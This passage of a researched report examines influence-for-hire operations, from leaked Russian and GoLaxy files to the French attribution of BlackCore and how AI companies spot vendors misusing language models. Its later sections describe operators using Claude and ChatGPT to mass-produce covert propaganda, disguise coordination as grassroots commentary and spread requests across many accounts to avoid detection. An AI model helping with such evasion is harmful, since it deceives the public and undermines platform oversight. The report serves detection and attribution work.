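*Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, February 2026) describes 76 internal documents from a Russian network known as Politology, which its members call "the Company". An anonymous sender gave the files, 1,431 pages in Russian, to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper. Associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, formerly ran the network. European security sources told the reporters that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, was supervising it directly by the end of 2023. The reporters judged the files authentic after comparing them with open sources and earlier investigations and consulting European security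 sources. Neither the SVR nor the people they identified in the network answered their questions.

The Company is a state-led contractor that serves Russia's foreign policy, so it is a poor guide to firms that sell to any buyer. Its planners wrote about creating a belt of Russia-friendly regimes across Africa, and asked the SVR to get an agent into the leadership of a United Nations mission. By contrast, Hanan's brother told the undercover reporters that Team Jorge refused only three kinds of work: anything in Israel, American party politics, and anything against Vladimir Putin.

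A political party pays a vendor it hires, but the Company's agents recorded requests for money from the parties they were helping. *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026) cites a memo saying that the secretary general of South Africa's governing party, the ANC, asked for $300,000 towards a party congress. He calls the account nonsense and says the party never asked for Moscow's support or received any. The Company also buys from the commercial trade, paying local journalists and influencers for articles and posts, sometimes through a local go-between.

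The financial records are the most useful part of the leak. The budget for January to October 2024 came to nearly $7.3 million, or about $730,000 a month (the article's summary gives the same number in euros). Spending on placed articles often exceeded $300,000 a month. These articles cost up to $600 in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina, and one on Libya cost as much as $10,000. South African influencers received an average of $150 for each post on X attacking the opposition Democratic Alliance. One of them confirmed to Layan and Peruchon that he charges about that much for a sponsored post, but denied working for Russian agents.

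Ten months of political and media work in some 30 countries cost the Company only a little more than Hanan wanted for two months in Chad. The services differ, since Hanan was also offering to hack opponents, but the comparison suggests that his minimum price left plenty of room for bargaining or profit.

The results that the agents reported to their superiors deserve less trust. They claimed to have reached 3.6 million people with a campaign blaming the DA for South Africa's energy crisis, and 1.2 million with a forged hotel booking meant to suggest that Helen Zille, a senior DA politician, had a young lover. Zille told the reporters that she had never heard of it. The consultancy Murmur Intelligence reviewed several of the campaigns and concluded that their impact was far smaller than the agents had claimed. For the campaign called "DA Racists", it found only 214 posts. That count does not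 show exactly how much the agents exaggerated, because the reach figures are for other campaigns and 214 posts by people with large followings could still reach many readers.

Agents also reported official reactions as results. In Namibia they forged a letter claiming that Britain was secretly funding an opposition party in return for oil benefits. The British envoy denied the claim in a newspaper interview, and the agents cited the denial as evidence of how widely the story had spread. Unlike the reach figures, the interview is public. It shows that diplomats knew about the forgery, but not how many voters saw or believed it. The ruling party's candidate won with 58% of the vote, and the files don't show what share she would have won without the letter.

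According to the Company's account, its strategists first backed Madagascar's sitting president in the 2018 presidential election, found that his support was no higher than 8%, and switched to Andry Rajoelina, who won. They then reported that Russian specialists had changed the result. Layan and Peruchon could not determine whether the Russians had organised the bloc of candidates that rallied to Rajoelina or had joined an effort already under way. The Company also claimed credit for Mali's new mining code and said it had played a decisive role in creating the alliance between Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Peruchon and colleagues write that the people who wrote the files gloss over failures and sometimes take credit for what other organisations achieved.

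The leaked files of the Social Design Agency, one of the contractors behind the Doppelganger campaign, call for the same caution.

### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing technology company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to a set of PDFs in Chinese. He pasted parts of them into a language model that night to find out what they were, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. He then took them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, who was very sceptical at first. An employee appears to have leaked the documents in a dispute over pay and working conditions. The university has since published the 399-page collection as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. Most of the pages are undated.

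The leaked files include a script for a presentation to leaders of the Academy, in which GoLaxy's researchers described four abilities of GoPro, their "intelligent propaganda" system. It would detect political events abroad by collecting data from news sites and social media, then identify the key people involved. It had already picked out more than 3,000 key participants in the argument over the 2020 national security law, and over 100 opinion leaders, from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users the team monitored. It would also help write material suited to those people, including several reworded versions of one text, and would post and comment automatically from fake accounts on several platforms. In a companion text, the researchers wrote that China's Ministry of State Security and military intelligence, among others, already used parts of the technology.

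The presenters said their network had several hundred fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. They called this the first step of a long march, said the system still fell short of what the state needed for its struggle over opinion abroad, and noted that they had no dedicated state funding. Researchers asking for money have a reason to stress what is missing, so this admission was not entirely against their interest. But they also had reason to make the existing network sound large, and still claimed only several hundred accounts. The script seems to date from around 2020, and the network may have grown since.

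Other pages are even more modest. Undated slides on next steps propose narrowing the project to Hong Kong's legislative election, raising a batch of accounts, and replying to anti-China posts with reasonable-sounding comments written by people with help from algorithms. They also propose integrating or adapting existing technology where possible instead of building it. A March 2024 specification for an intelligence-analysis platform lists many dashboards for following the American election, but it leaves the requirements for three analytical functions to be worked out with the client during construction.

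Goldstein and Benson drew a stronger conclusion. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, they wrote that GoLaxy was already running operations that slip AI-generated narratives into everyday online discussion. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) is more cautious. Its reporters found documents describing campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. They could not tell from the documents how effective the campaigns had been, or whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. Former American officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

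In a weekly report dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy analysts counted 634,448 posts and interactions, assessed each party's prospects, and recommended using an "online army" against the ruling party's attacks on its main rival. The report is evidence that GoLaxy gave this advice, but not that anyone acted on it, and the ruling party kept the presidency.

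In *Outsourcing Influence*, an essay for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) reads the files alongside Chinese procurement records and company websites. She reports that researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook. Because Western platforms had detected its activity, it had moved away from bulk automation towards accounts that behave more like individual people, which take more effort to run. She warns against exaggerating what such systems can do, but expects generative AI to ease the shortage of staff who know foreign languages.

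GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election-related work, and called The New York Times's information about it "misinformation". It said it was independent of any government agency. After the newspaper contacted it, staff began removing references to its national security work from its website. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. Former American officials told the Times that US spy agencies had information confirming that the company worked for Chinese intelligence.

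### S2T's brochure

A sales document is stronger evidence when outsiders can check it against something its author did not control. In 2022 a hacker collective called Guacamaya broke into Colombian military systems, and more than 500,000 documents reached the journalists of Forbidden Stories, who coordinated the Team Jorge investigation. *When your "friends" spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) describes a 93-page brochure from the leak, which was attached to an email between intelligence analysts. Rueckert traced the brochure to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace by matching its graphics and wording to the company's website. S2T is a surveillance company with current or former offices in Singapore, Sri Lanka, Britain and Israel.

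S2T sells what it calls open-source intelligence, which normally means collecting public information, but the brochure also offered a phishing tool for installing malware, advertising data for tracking phones, and fake accounts for approaching targets. In one diagram, an operator starts from a local political issue, works out a group's talking points, and spreads them through fake accounts that like and share one another's posts. The cover letter listed "anti-government activists" among the malicious groups the tools would help to fight.

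Independent evidence supports some of this. A reseller, Delta IT Solutions, confirmed that it had sent Colombia a proposal and had a distribution agreement with S2T, but said the army did not hire it. A former S2T employee said the company had long pitched active intelligence-gathering. According to trade data, an S2T subsidiary apparently made a shipment to Bangladesh's military intelligence directorate around the end of 2021. S2T did not respond to requests for comment.

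Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases involving commercial spyware vendors and surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, so the kind of product in the brochure is credible. It is unknown how well S2T's version worked or whether any customer used it to sway opinion, because a shipment record identifies a probable buyer but doesn't show what the buyer did next.

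### Discounting a sales claim

Vendors exaggerate because clients can check little beyond the output and can't openly survey the audience without risking exposure. A firm that admitted it could not promise a win would lose the contract to one that promised it.

Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Anthropic's model Claude to build dashboards that recorded likes and views, which ran into the millions for one senior official's account. One setting let the user choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. At the price the NATO centre paid in 2025, a million fake views on X cost about €64. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard's figures and saw no sign that the campaign had spread into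 real communities.

Some buyers would rather not check the results. Ohlberg explains that Chinese officials' careers suffer when public criticism gets out of hand, and that a 2016 directive made government units at every level responsible for responding to it promptly. This created a large market for monitoring and commenting services. These officials need proof that they acted, and a thick report full of numbers provides it. The Company's agents had a similar incentive when they wrote to their own superiors.

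Luck can also produce an impressive record. Suppose that none of the 65 firms in the Oxford survey had any effect, and that each had worked on five evenly matched elections. The chance of backing all five winners is one in 32, so about two firms could truthfully advertise a perfect record, and those are the firms candidates would hear about.

How much to discount a vendor's claim therefore depends on what is being claimed. A live demonstration that a third party can confirm, like the "11" on a Kenyan businessman's phone, is good evidence that the vendor can do what it showed, though not that it does so often. The number of accounts a vendor says it runs is best treated as an upper limit until outsiders find them. Reach figures that the vendor measured itself deserve very little weight, and a claim to have won an election deserves almost none without some evidence of how the vote would otherwise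 have gone. Payment records are better evidence than results reports, but the Company handled part of its budget in cash, and staff who handle cash can overstate what they spent.

Vendors exaggerate their abilities to clients and play them down to journalists, so both GoLaxy's pitch and its denial call for skepticism. Dismissing every claim would also be a mistake, because Hanan, who boasted the most, had in fact broken into the accounts.

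Inflated claims about a firm can keep circulating after it closes. A proposal in the GoLaxy papers argued for investment in intelligent propaganda by citing Cambridge Analytica, which it credited with helping Donald Trump win in 2016 and with important roles in Brexit and Ukraine's Orange Revolution. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had not taken part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries. The Orange Revolution began in 2004, about nine years before Cambridge Analytica existed.

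## How platforms and public investigators trace a firm

Undercover reporters and leakers start with a vendor and try to find out what it did, but most investigators start with a few odd accounts or an unfamiliar website and have to find out who runs them. They can usually show that the accounts share an operator. Identifying the company is much harder, because they have to find a place where the operator used something that belongs to a real person or business, which often depends on the operator making a mistake.

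### From odd accounts to a company

A campaign against French candidates in early 2026, which investigators linked to a firm called BlackCore, illustrates most of the steps. Investigators start by saving what they find, because evidence tends to disappear once a campaign is exposed. According to VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, most of the central fake accounts disappeared soon after *Le Monde* exposed part of the French campaign on 9 March. Much of VIGINUM's technical report of 11 June 2026 relies on archived copies.

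Timing is often the quickest sign of common control. On 6 March, 21 Facebook accounts posted the same link under one politician's post between 00:01 and 00:02. On another page, nine of the 18 visible comments on a video were posted at 12:40 on the same day. Coincidence can't explain these patterns, but investigators can't tell from timing alone who gave the instruction.

Websites leave better traces, including registration dates, server addresses and metadata, the hidden information that software stores in a file. Four of the French sites shared such details. Two went up on the same day on the same server, and images on three had the same author's name in their metadata.

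A trace shared by two sites is stronger evidence of a common owner when the trace is rare. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that two sites have the same owner, and that one owner would always leave the same trace on both. If one site in ten has that trace anyway, finding it on both raises the estimate only to about 53%. If one site in ten thousand has it, the estimate rises to 99.9%. A mail server that only three domains use is therefore much stronger evidence than a popular page template.

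Each new link leads investigators to more accounts. Operators like old accounts, as the market for aged ones shows, but a vendor that reuses accounts to save money gives investigators a partial record of its earlier work. Two Facebook accounts with French names that had joined French political groups later took other names and gave their locations as Tel Aviv and Rishon LeZion. Other accounts had earlier joined neighbourhood groups in New York.

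Investigators usually link an operation to a company through something the operator had to buy, build or advertise, such as a login page with a developer's name in the title, a review left for a freelance designer, a phone number, or an employee's LinkedIn profile. Whoever ran one French smear site seems to have uploaded a screenshot of their own desktop to it by accident. The screenshot showed some of the tools they used and a date in a format that is unusual in France.

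Outsiders and platforms see different parts of this evidence.

| Trace | What anyone can see | What only the platform can see |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Names, photos, creation dates, and on some services past usernames and a rough location | The phone number and email behind the account, login addresses and devices |
| Timing | When public posts and comments appeared, and when accounts joined some groups | When accounts logged in, and much of what the operators have since deleted |
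| Page administrators | On Facebook, how many people manage a page and in which countries | Which accounts those people use |
| Advertising and payment | The advertisement, its dates, its audience and its approximate reach | Who paid, and with which card or account |
| Staff | LinkedIn profiles, freelance marketplaces, company registers | Whether an employee's own account shares a device with the fake ones |

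The right-hand column shows why platforms can often name a firm when outsiders can only suspect one. But a platform can see only what happens on its own service. Registrars and hosting companies hold the customer records for websites, and usually hand them over only to a court or the police. VIGINUM, which works only from publicly accessible content (Confrontations Europe, 2024), has neither kind of access.

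NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) sorts evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual kinds, and its framework ends with a stated level of confidence. That level matters because a long chain of evidence leading to a company is weaker than any one of its links. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of four independent links, the probability that the whole chain holds is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A second chain of the same quality, with no links in common, would raise the chance that at least one holds to about 88%. Investigators therefore look for separate chains of evidence leading to the same firm.

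### Meta's record, and STOIC

Meta has used private records to trace for-hire firms for longer than any other company that publishes its results. It has counted dozens of them since 2017, and for years it usually named the firm when it could.

In the same week of May 2024, Meta and OpenAI both reported on STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one group that it linked to the firm. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and commented on the war in Gaza under posts by politicians and news outlets. OpenAI reported that people working for STOIC had used its models to write articles and comments for several platforms. Meta could see who controlled the accounts and what they posted, and OpenAI could see the drafting. Because the companies used different records, their reports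 together are stronger evidence than either alone, unless they had shared findings beforehand. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a legal demand to stop.

Meta still publishes this work, but seemingly less often. It used to report every quarter, but one of its 2025 reports covered two quarters, and the latest, from August 2026, is labeled a half-year report. The latest also gives outsiders less to check, because Meta did not name the firm behind the Israeli network that likely worked for several clients.

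### Three candidates in France

France Unbowed (La France Insoumise, or LFI) is a hard-left, pro-Palestinian party. Three of its members of parliament ran for mayor in the elections of 15 and 22 March 2026: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Between 9 and 19 February, someone set up four websites targeting them and their party.

One posed as the blog of "Sophie", a supposed former colleague of Delogu, who accused him of rape. Another carried a letter, supposedly from Delogu, offering a calendar of photographs of himself, some nude, to raise money for Gaza. The site about Piquemal belonged to a set of pages that accused him of child abuse and of supporting terrorism. The fourth, "L'Alternative 2026", posed as a guide for Muslim voters. It listed 108 left-wing candidates, mostly from LFI, next to demands such as a religious legal system,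 so that the candidates seemed to support them. VIGINUM classifies these claims as manifestly inaccurate or misleading.

A network of Facebook pages and accounts on X, Instagram and TikTok promoted the sites. One page impersonated Enfance et Partage, a French child-protection charity. It copied the charity's real posts for a week, then published three posts about a supposed criminal inquiry into Piquemal. Those three drew no reactions. Two other Facebook pages targeted Guiraud, mainly attacking his positions on Gaza.

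The operators also staged a quarrel over L'Alternative 2026. A fake Catholic nationalist movement, "Renaissance Catholique Nationale", warned the public about it, while accounts using the name of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved radical Islamist group, praised it. VIGINUM thinks the quarrel was probably meant to draw attention to both sides and to polarise debate about Muslims in France. The operators also paid a placement service, of a kind common on vendors' price lists, to put an article promoting L'Alternative 2026 on legitimate websites, including that of the Associated Press.

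Some of the campaign took place offline. Flyers with a QR code leading to Sophie's blog appeared in Marseille, and VIGINUM matched photographs of them to five spots in the city. A TikTok video showed people in Paris with the invented Catholic movement's flag and flyer. The operation therefore had at least some people acting for it in France.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the operation. VIGINUM found five shares of the L'Alternative 2026 site on social media. Of the 416 accounts that followed Sophie on X, 403 were created on 4 March, and four days later only 13 followers remained. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, told Pédech (2026) in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* that none of the four foreign operations her agency detected around the elections had spread beyond its own accounts and sites. By that description, this operation, which VIGINUM calls Rokh Solis, was a Category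 Two on the Breakout Scale.

Delogu filed a police complaint on 2 March, according to a member of parliament's written question to the Assemblée nationale. AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026), published the day after *Le Monde*'s article and five days before the first round, reported the first official confirmation that a foreign campaign was under way. Delogu said Israel was targeting him over his stance on Gaza. The satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* later reported that the authorities suspected an Israeli firm, but did not name it.

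The day before the second round, hostile advertisements about Piquemal also appeared on the second-hand clothing app Vinted and the website of the newspaper *La Dépêche du Midi*. Ertel (2026) reports in *'Attack on our democracy'* that Piquemal still did not know who had paid for them. Officials who spoke to the press counted disparaging advertisements as part of the campaign, but VIGINUM's technical report does not cover them, so someone else may have been responsible.

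### How the trail led to BlackCore

On 13 May Reuters named BlackCore, citing three people familiar with the French inquiry. BlackCore called itself "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company" and offered to shape narratives for governments and political campaigns. Reuters could not find it in Israeli corporate records or verify where it was based and who was behind it. BlackCore did not answer repeated messages, and its website and LinkedIn page went offline.

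Reuters had also obtained documents in which BlackCore claimed credit for a social media operation on behalf of an African government. The source supplied them on condition that Reuters withhold certain details. When Reuters asked Meta about that operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign. Meta had removed the accounts and said the activity originated in Israel, but did not say who was responsible.

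That exchange may be the best single piece of evidence against the firm, because it links a vendor's private claim to a platform's private records. However, vendors sometimes take credit for other people's work, and someone who wanted to damage BlackCore could have doctored the documents. Doctoring now seems less likely, since VIGINUM later found material about work for Angola's government on BlackCore's own domain.

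The French newspaper *Libération* and Israel's *Haaretz* published their first findings within days of Reuters. They traced a subdomain of BlackCore's website to a server in Britain that had also hosted two other domains, Electric Marinade and Omri Systems. Some of the addresses led to unfinished login pages whose titles suggested tools for online influence. One page displayed the name of Galacticos, a Tel Aviv company.

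Galacticos acknowledged that the Omri Systems domain belonged to a product it was developing, but told the newspapers that the product was not usable and had never been in operation. It denied ever owning or using Electric Marinade, and denied any link to BlackCore. Ertel reports that executives of a second Tel Aviv company, SNI Digital, also denied a connection.

VIGINUM later found that the same server's configuration named Electric Marinade and Omri Systems together. This casts some doubt on Galacticos's denial, but it shows only that whoever set up the server worked with both domains. A contractor with several customers could have done that without Galacticos owning both.

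In a second article, *BlackCore : avant l'opération anti-LFI, une fausse ONG d'aide à la Palestine*, Guiton and Benjakob (2026) followed Electric Marinade's mail server to "Sadaqah Palestine", a charity that asked for card donations for Gaza and seems never to have existed. Its page was gone, and the Internet Archive had only an empty copy, but Microsoft's search engine Bing had kept the text.

The charity's Facebook account had about 4,000 followers. Meta's public advertising library showed that it had bought four advertising campaigns between 27 October and 4 November 2025, all aimed at people in Britain. More than 2,000 accounts saw the largest. The library is useful because it preserves advertisements from accounts that no longer exist, but it did not show whose money had paid for these ones. Guiton and Benjakob concluded that the site was a lure, but could not say whether its makers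 wanted money, the personal data of Palestinian sympathisers, or something else.

On 20 May, French Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez promised to publish a full report on the operation, Reuters reported. A week later, Stargardter reported in *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections* that prosecutors had opened an inquiry into whether a foreign state had targeted the candidates.

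### What VIGINUM found

VIGINUM published its technical report on 11 June. The agency does not have to identify a company to establish foreign digital interference, which it defines by four criteria: manifestly inaccurate or misleading content; artificial or automated, massive and deliberate distribution; direct or indirect involvement of a foreign actor; and potential harm to the nation's fundamental interests. As signs of foreign involvement, it cited Hebrew characters in file names on one site, a TikTok account located in Israel, and fake accounts that shared posts by ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. It did not say that ELNET had any part in the campaign, and anyone can share an organisation's posts without its permission.

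The case against BlackCore rests on separate evidence, of uneven strength.

The link through Angola seems the most solid. VIGINUM found 48 Facebook accounts with Portuguese-sounding names and AI-generated photographs that promoted posts by Angola's government and its ruling party, the MPLA. Two of the renamed accounts from the French campaign had liked posts by these accounts. One of the 48 had earlier used a French name, and some of the group's comments under official Angolan announcements were in French. BlackCore's domain had a page about training for the Angolan government in February 2026. If one operator ran both sets of accounts, and BlackCore was working for Angola at the time, BlackCore is the obvious candidate for that operator.

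In a footnote, VIGINUM cites a 2022 Stanford Internet Observatory report on another Israeli company, Mind Force, and its operations in Angola. So BlackCore was not the first Israeli firm in this business in Angola.

BlackCore's methods also matched. On a demonstration page, the firm claimed about 1,600 avatars across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and said its strategy included joining online communities such as Facebook groups. VIGINUM had found 39 fake accounts doing this in France, 23 of which joined the same right-wing group on the same day in September 2025. But joining groups is common practice, so many vendors would match. The 1,600 figure is a sales claim, well above the number of personas that VIGINUM tied to the French and Angolan work.

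BlackCore's domain dates from 22 August 2025, and ten of the 16 accounts that VIGINUM lists in the campaign's network on X changed or took their usernames that month. The timing is suggestive, but a month is a long period and many accounts change their names.

One tool on the shared server searched for Facebook groups related to a topic, and another, titled "Avatar Data Generator by Galacticos AI", was probably for managing personas. VIGINUM gives no direct evidence that anyone used these tools to make the French accounts.

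Reactions on LinkedIn provided another link. BlackCore had published a single post there. VIGINUM lists 30 accounts that reacted to it, and 26 of them had also reacted to a post connected to a Tel Aviv law firm that shares an address with Galacticos. VIGINUM thinks the accounts are fake. The same person or company might have promoted both posts, but unrelated customers can also buy likes from the same seller.

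One of VIGINUM's links is probably weak evidence. The person who ordered the fake charity's logo on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, had also commissioned a website for an Israeli company, and VIGINUM notes that this site used the same server addresses as BlackCore's. Those appear to be the default addresses that Wix, a popular website builder, gives its customers, in which case a huge number of unrelated sites share them.

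VIGINUM then mapped a circle of Israeli companies and entrepreneurs around Galacticos, including a former head of Israel's national cyber directorate who now backs start-ups. The links it lists include a shared address, photographs from a reception and mutual follows on Instagram. These show that some of the people know each other, which is normal in one city's technology industry. VIGINUM says it cannot specify the exact role of the operators.

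### New York, Scotland and Togo

At a press conference on the day of the report, VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the same methods also appeared to have been used in operations in Angola, Togo, the Scottish elections and New York's 2025 mayoral election (Stargardter, 2026). The evidence for Angola is much stronger than for the other three.

VIGINUM found that a handful of the French campaign's accounts had joined American groups in October 2025, including one for New York's Woodhaven neighbourhood. Two had reposted material from the page of Andrew Cuomo, who was running against Zohran Mamdani, a critic of Israel. This shows that somebody used the accounts around the election, but two accounts reposting a candidate are barely a campaign. They may be all that remains of a larger one, or an abandoned trial.

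The Scottish activity was larger. Between 6 January and 8 May 2026, at least 256 accounts on X left about 1,400 comments (five to six per account on average), mostly under posts by First Minister John Swinney, his party and his official government account. Swinney has called the situation in Gaza a man-made humanitarian catastrophe.

Several links separate these accounts from BlackCore, however. The group of accounts that commented on Swinney's posts also commented for the fake charity, the charity is linked to Electric Marinade through the mail server, and Electric Marinade is linked to the server that hosted a BlackCore page. The first link is the weakest. VIGINUM says these accounts mostly promote lifestyle and cryptocurrency posts and only occasionally take part in political operations, which is how commercial engagement accounts behave. When the NATO centre in Riga bought comments, the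 accounts that delivered them were also serving other customers. Whoever ordered the comments on Swinney's posts may have used the same supplier as the people behind the charity.

VIGINUM found a TikTok account located in Israel that promoted the opening of an Israeli hospital in Togo. It also found a freelancer's order for videos apparently aimed at Togolese or Gabonese viewers. Promoting a hospital is ordinary publicity unless the account conceals who is behind it. The governments of Togo and Angola did not immediately respond to Reuters.

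Meta's unnamed Israeli network from August overlaps with this list in Togo, Angola, France and Britain, but the overlap doesn't show whether one firm was behind both. Meta described its network as attacking Angola's government, while the accounts VIGINUM found were praising it. One vendor could conceivably do both for different clients, and more than one Israeli vendor could be working in the same countries.

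### Training officials in Angola

The latest substantial findings come from *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire*, published by The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto on 17 September 2026. Fittarelli, Scott-Railton and Scott examined BlackCore's digital infrastructure and identified a training programme that the firm gave to government employees in Angola. As part of the programme, trainees launched a supervised influence operation on a real audience.

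According to Zazoom's *Ecco come un'azienda israeliana di marketing insegna ai governi a disinformare* (2026), which summarises an article by the Italian outlet InsideOver, the training lasted about three months in 2026. It aimed to create positive stories about the government's work, develop fake profiles and spread content more widely on social media. The African operation in the documents that Reuters saw began in January and also lasted about three months (14 weeks), so the unnamed African government was very probably Angola's.

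The Citizen Lab also describes how BlackCore builds fake profiles, amplifies content, markets itself and reports results to clients. *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the note, compares the product to a ready-made conveyor belt that takes a client from personas and posts through artificial promotion to analytics. Those analytics deserve the same caution as other vendors' dashboards.

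Teaching officials to run an operation themselves makes the firm harder to trace in the long run. While BlackCore supervises, its servers, templates and reused accounts can reveal its involvement. Once the officials work alone, on their own phones and in their own country, a platform would see what looks like a domestic government campaign, and the firm that designed it might leave no trace. But training also produces timetables and teaching material, which investigators may find if the firm stores them carelessly. BlackCore had put its Angolan plan on its own website.

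### How sure each body was

The investigators and officials used quite different language about BlackCore. The VIGINUM phrases are translations from French.

| Who, in 2026 | On BlackCore's role in France | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 13 May | French authorities were "examining whether" it ran the campaign "at least in part" | Who was behind BlackCore, and where it was based |
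| Meta, to Reuters, May | The African operation's network was tied to the French campaign | It named no culprit |
| VIGINUM, technical report, 11 June | An Israeli company was "probably" behind the campaigns, and BlackCore's strategies resembled those it observed | The company's identity and exact role with "a sufficient level of confidence" |
| Brillant, 11 June | Technical work had led VIGINUM to BlackCore | "The sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist" |
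| Dhiver, to Pédech, June | Rokh Solis "could" share characteristics with BlackCore's activity | Any client, using open sources |
| The Citizen Lab, 17 September | It calls BlackCore "an Israeli influence-for-hire company" and the French campaigns "alleged" | |

VIGINUM reserved "a high level of confidence" for narrower findings, such as that the four websites formed one system and that the fake charity page and the pages about Guiraud belonged to the same operation. It says an Israeli company was "probably" behind the campaigns, but also that it can't identify the private company responsible with enough confidence. These statements are consistent if BlackCore is a trading name. VIGINUM found no legal entity called BlackCore, so it could tie the campaign to the name without knowing which registered company or people were using it.

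Dhiver's "could" is weaker than Brillant's statement, although both spoke for the same agency in the same month. An official has reasons to sound definite at a press conference beside the prime minister, and a technical service has reasons to hedge in a long interview. The written report is the better guide to what the agency concluded, and "probably" seems a fair reading of the report's evidence.

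BlackCore has never publicly answered the allegations. Israel's foreign ministry told Reuters it was not aware of the firm. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France had asked Israel for explanations. The Israeli embassy in Paris replied that it was waiting for details from the French inquiry so it could conduct its own, and that Israel had no intention of interfering in French politics.

Nobody has publicly identified who commissioned the French campaign. Brillant's "if indeed they exist" leaves open the possibility that there was no client and that the operators acted on their own, out of conviction or to have something to show customers. Guiton and Benjakob wrote in June that every lead, domestic or foreign, was still open. Piquemal suspects that pro-Israel groups close to the mayor who defeated him may have played a part in the smears, and he named ELNET and Crif. He offered no evidence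 that the mayor or either group paid a vendor, and none of the three replied to Ertel.

The prosecutors can investigate further than VIGINUM could. Their inquiry includes elements of separate inquiries in Marseille and Toulouse, according to Reuters. With a judge's authority, they can ask for hosting and payment records, including those of the placement service that put the L'Alternative 2026 article online and the advertising companies that showed the attacks on Piquemal. They can also look for the people who put up the flyers. Delogu's lawyer told Ertel that these people were physically on French territory, which makes them easier to question than a firm with no registered name. As of early December 2026, no public finding since the Citizen Lab's note appears to have named a client.

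## What AI companies see when vendors use their models

VIGINUM's investigators worked backwards from accounts that had already posted. A company that sells access to a language model can see an operation earlier, because operators type their plans, target lists and drafts into the model before publishing. They also use it for office work. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and that this provided information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia.

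Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report that its visibility into an operation "ends once it's live". After that, its staff depend on open sources, press reports and what other companies tell them. They can often find sentences their model wrote by searching the web, but they can't see who controls the accounts that posted them, unlike Meta, which can on its own services. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators matched batches of comments to accounts on X and Telegram but could not work out how the text had reached those accounts.

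An AI company's record of a vendor's activity most closely resembles a leaked file, since both contain what operators wrote for colleagues and clients, including boasts. According to OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), a network of about 150 fake accounts would once have needed a large team of trolls, with the costs and leak risks that involves. A vendor that replaces writers with a model has fewer people who might talk to a journalist, but it leaves a written record with a company it does not control.

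### Habits that give vendors away

Vendors make money by producing a lot of text cheaply, so their requests are repetitive. Anthropic traced one account to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Every prompt from the account specified the same JSON structure (a format that software can read directly), with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. A marketer in Kenya requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50. In Bangladesh, a one-man operation that favoured the Awami League, a party now out of power, used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operator spread these requests over 29 Claude accounts.

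Vendors also reuse infrastructure. LKM's sites looked like unrelated local newsrooms, but they all ran from a single hosted installation, which let Anthropic connect them to one account.

An operator's mix of work can also suggest that it is a commercial vendor. The operators of Stop News, a Russian network of sites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for commercial companies as well, including some for unlicensed online gambling. A state propaganda office would have little reason to promote gambling, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the mix as consistent with a marketing company that sells covert campaigns alongside ordinary advertising.

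None of these habits is suspicious by itself. Programmers often ask for JSON, and honest social media managers request many posts at once. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behaviour over time instead of judging single prompts.

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an influence vendor, and a filter catches 95% of those accounts while wrongly flagging one ordinary account in 1,000. Out of every 100,000 accounts, the filter would flag about 101, and at most one of them would be a vendor's. If investigators added a second, unrelated signal of the same quality, about 90% of the accounts flagged by both would be vendors'. In practice, signals are rarely unrelated, because a busy but legitimate marketing agency will trip several of them.

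A few requests are much easier to interpret. The Kenyan marketer told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign, which an honest client would have no reason to ask for.

### One vendor at two AI companies

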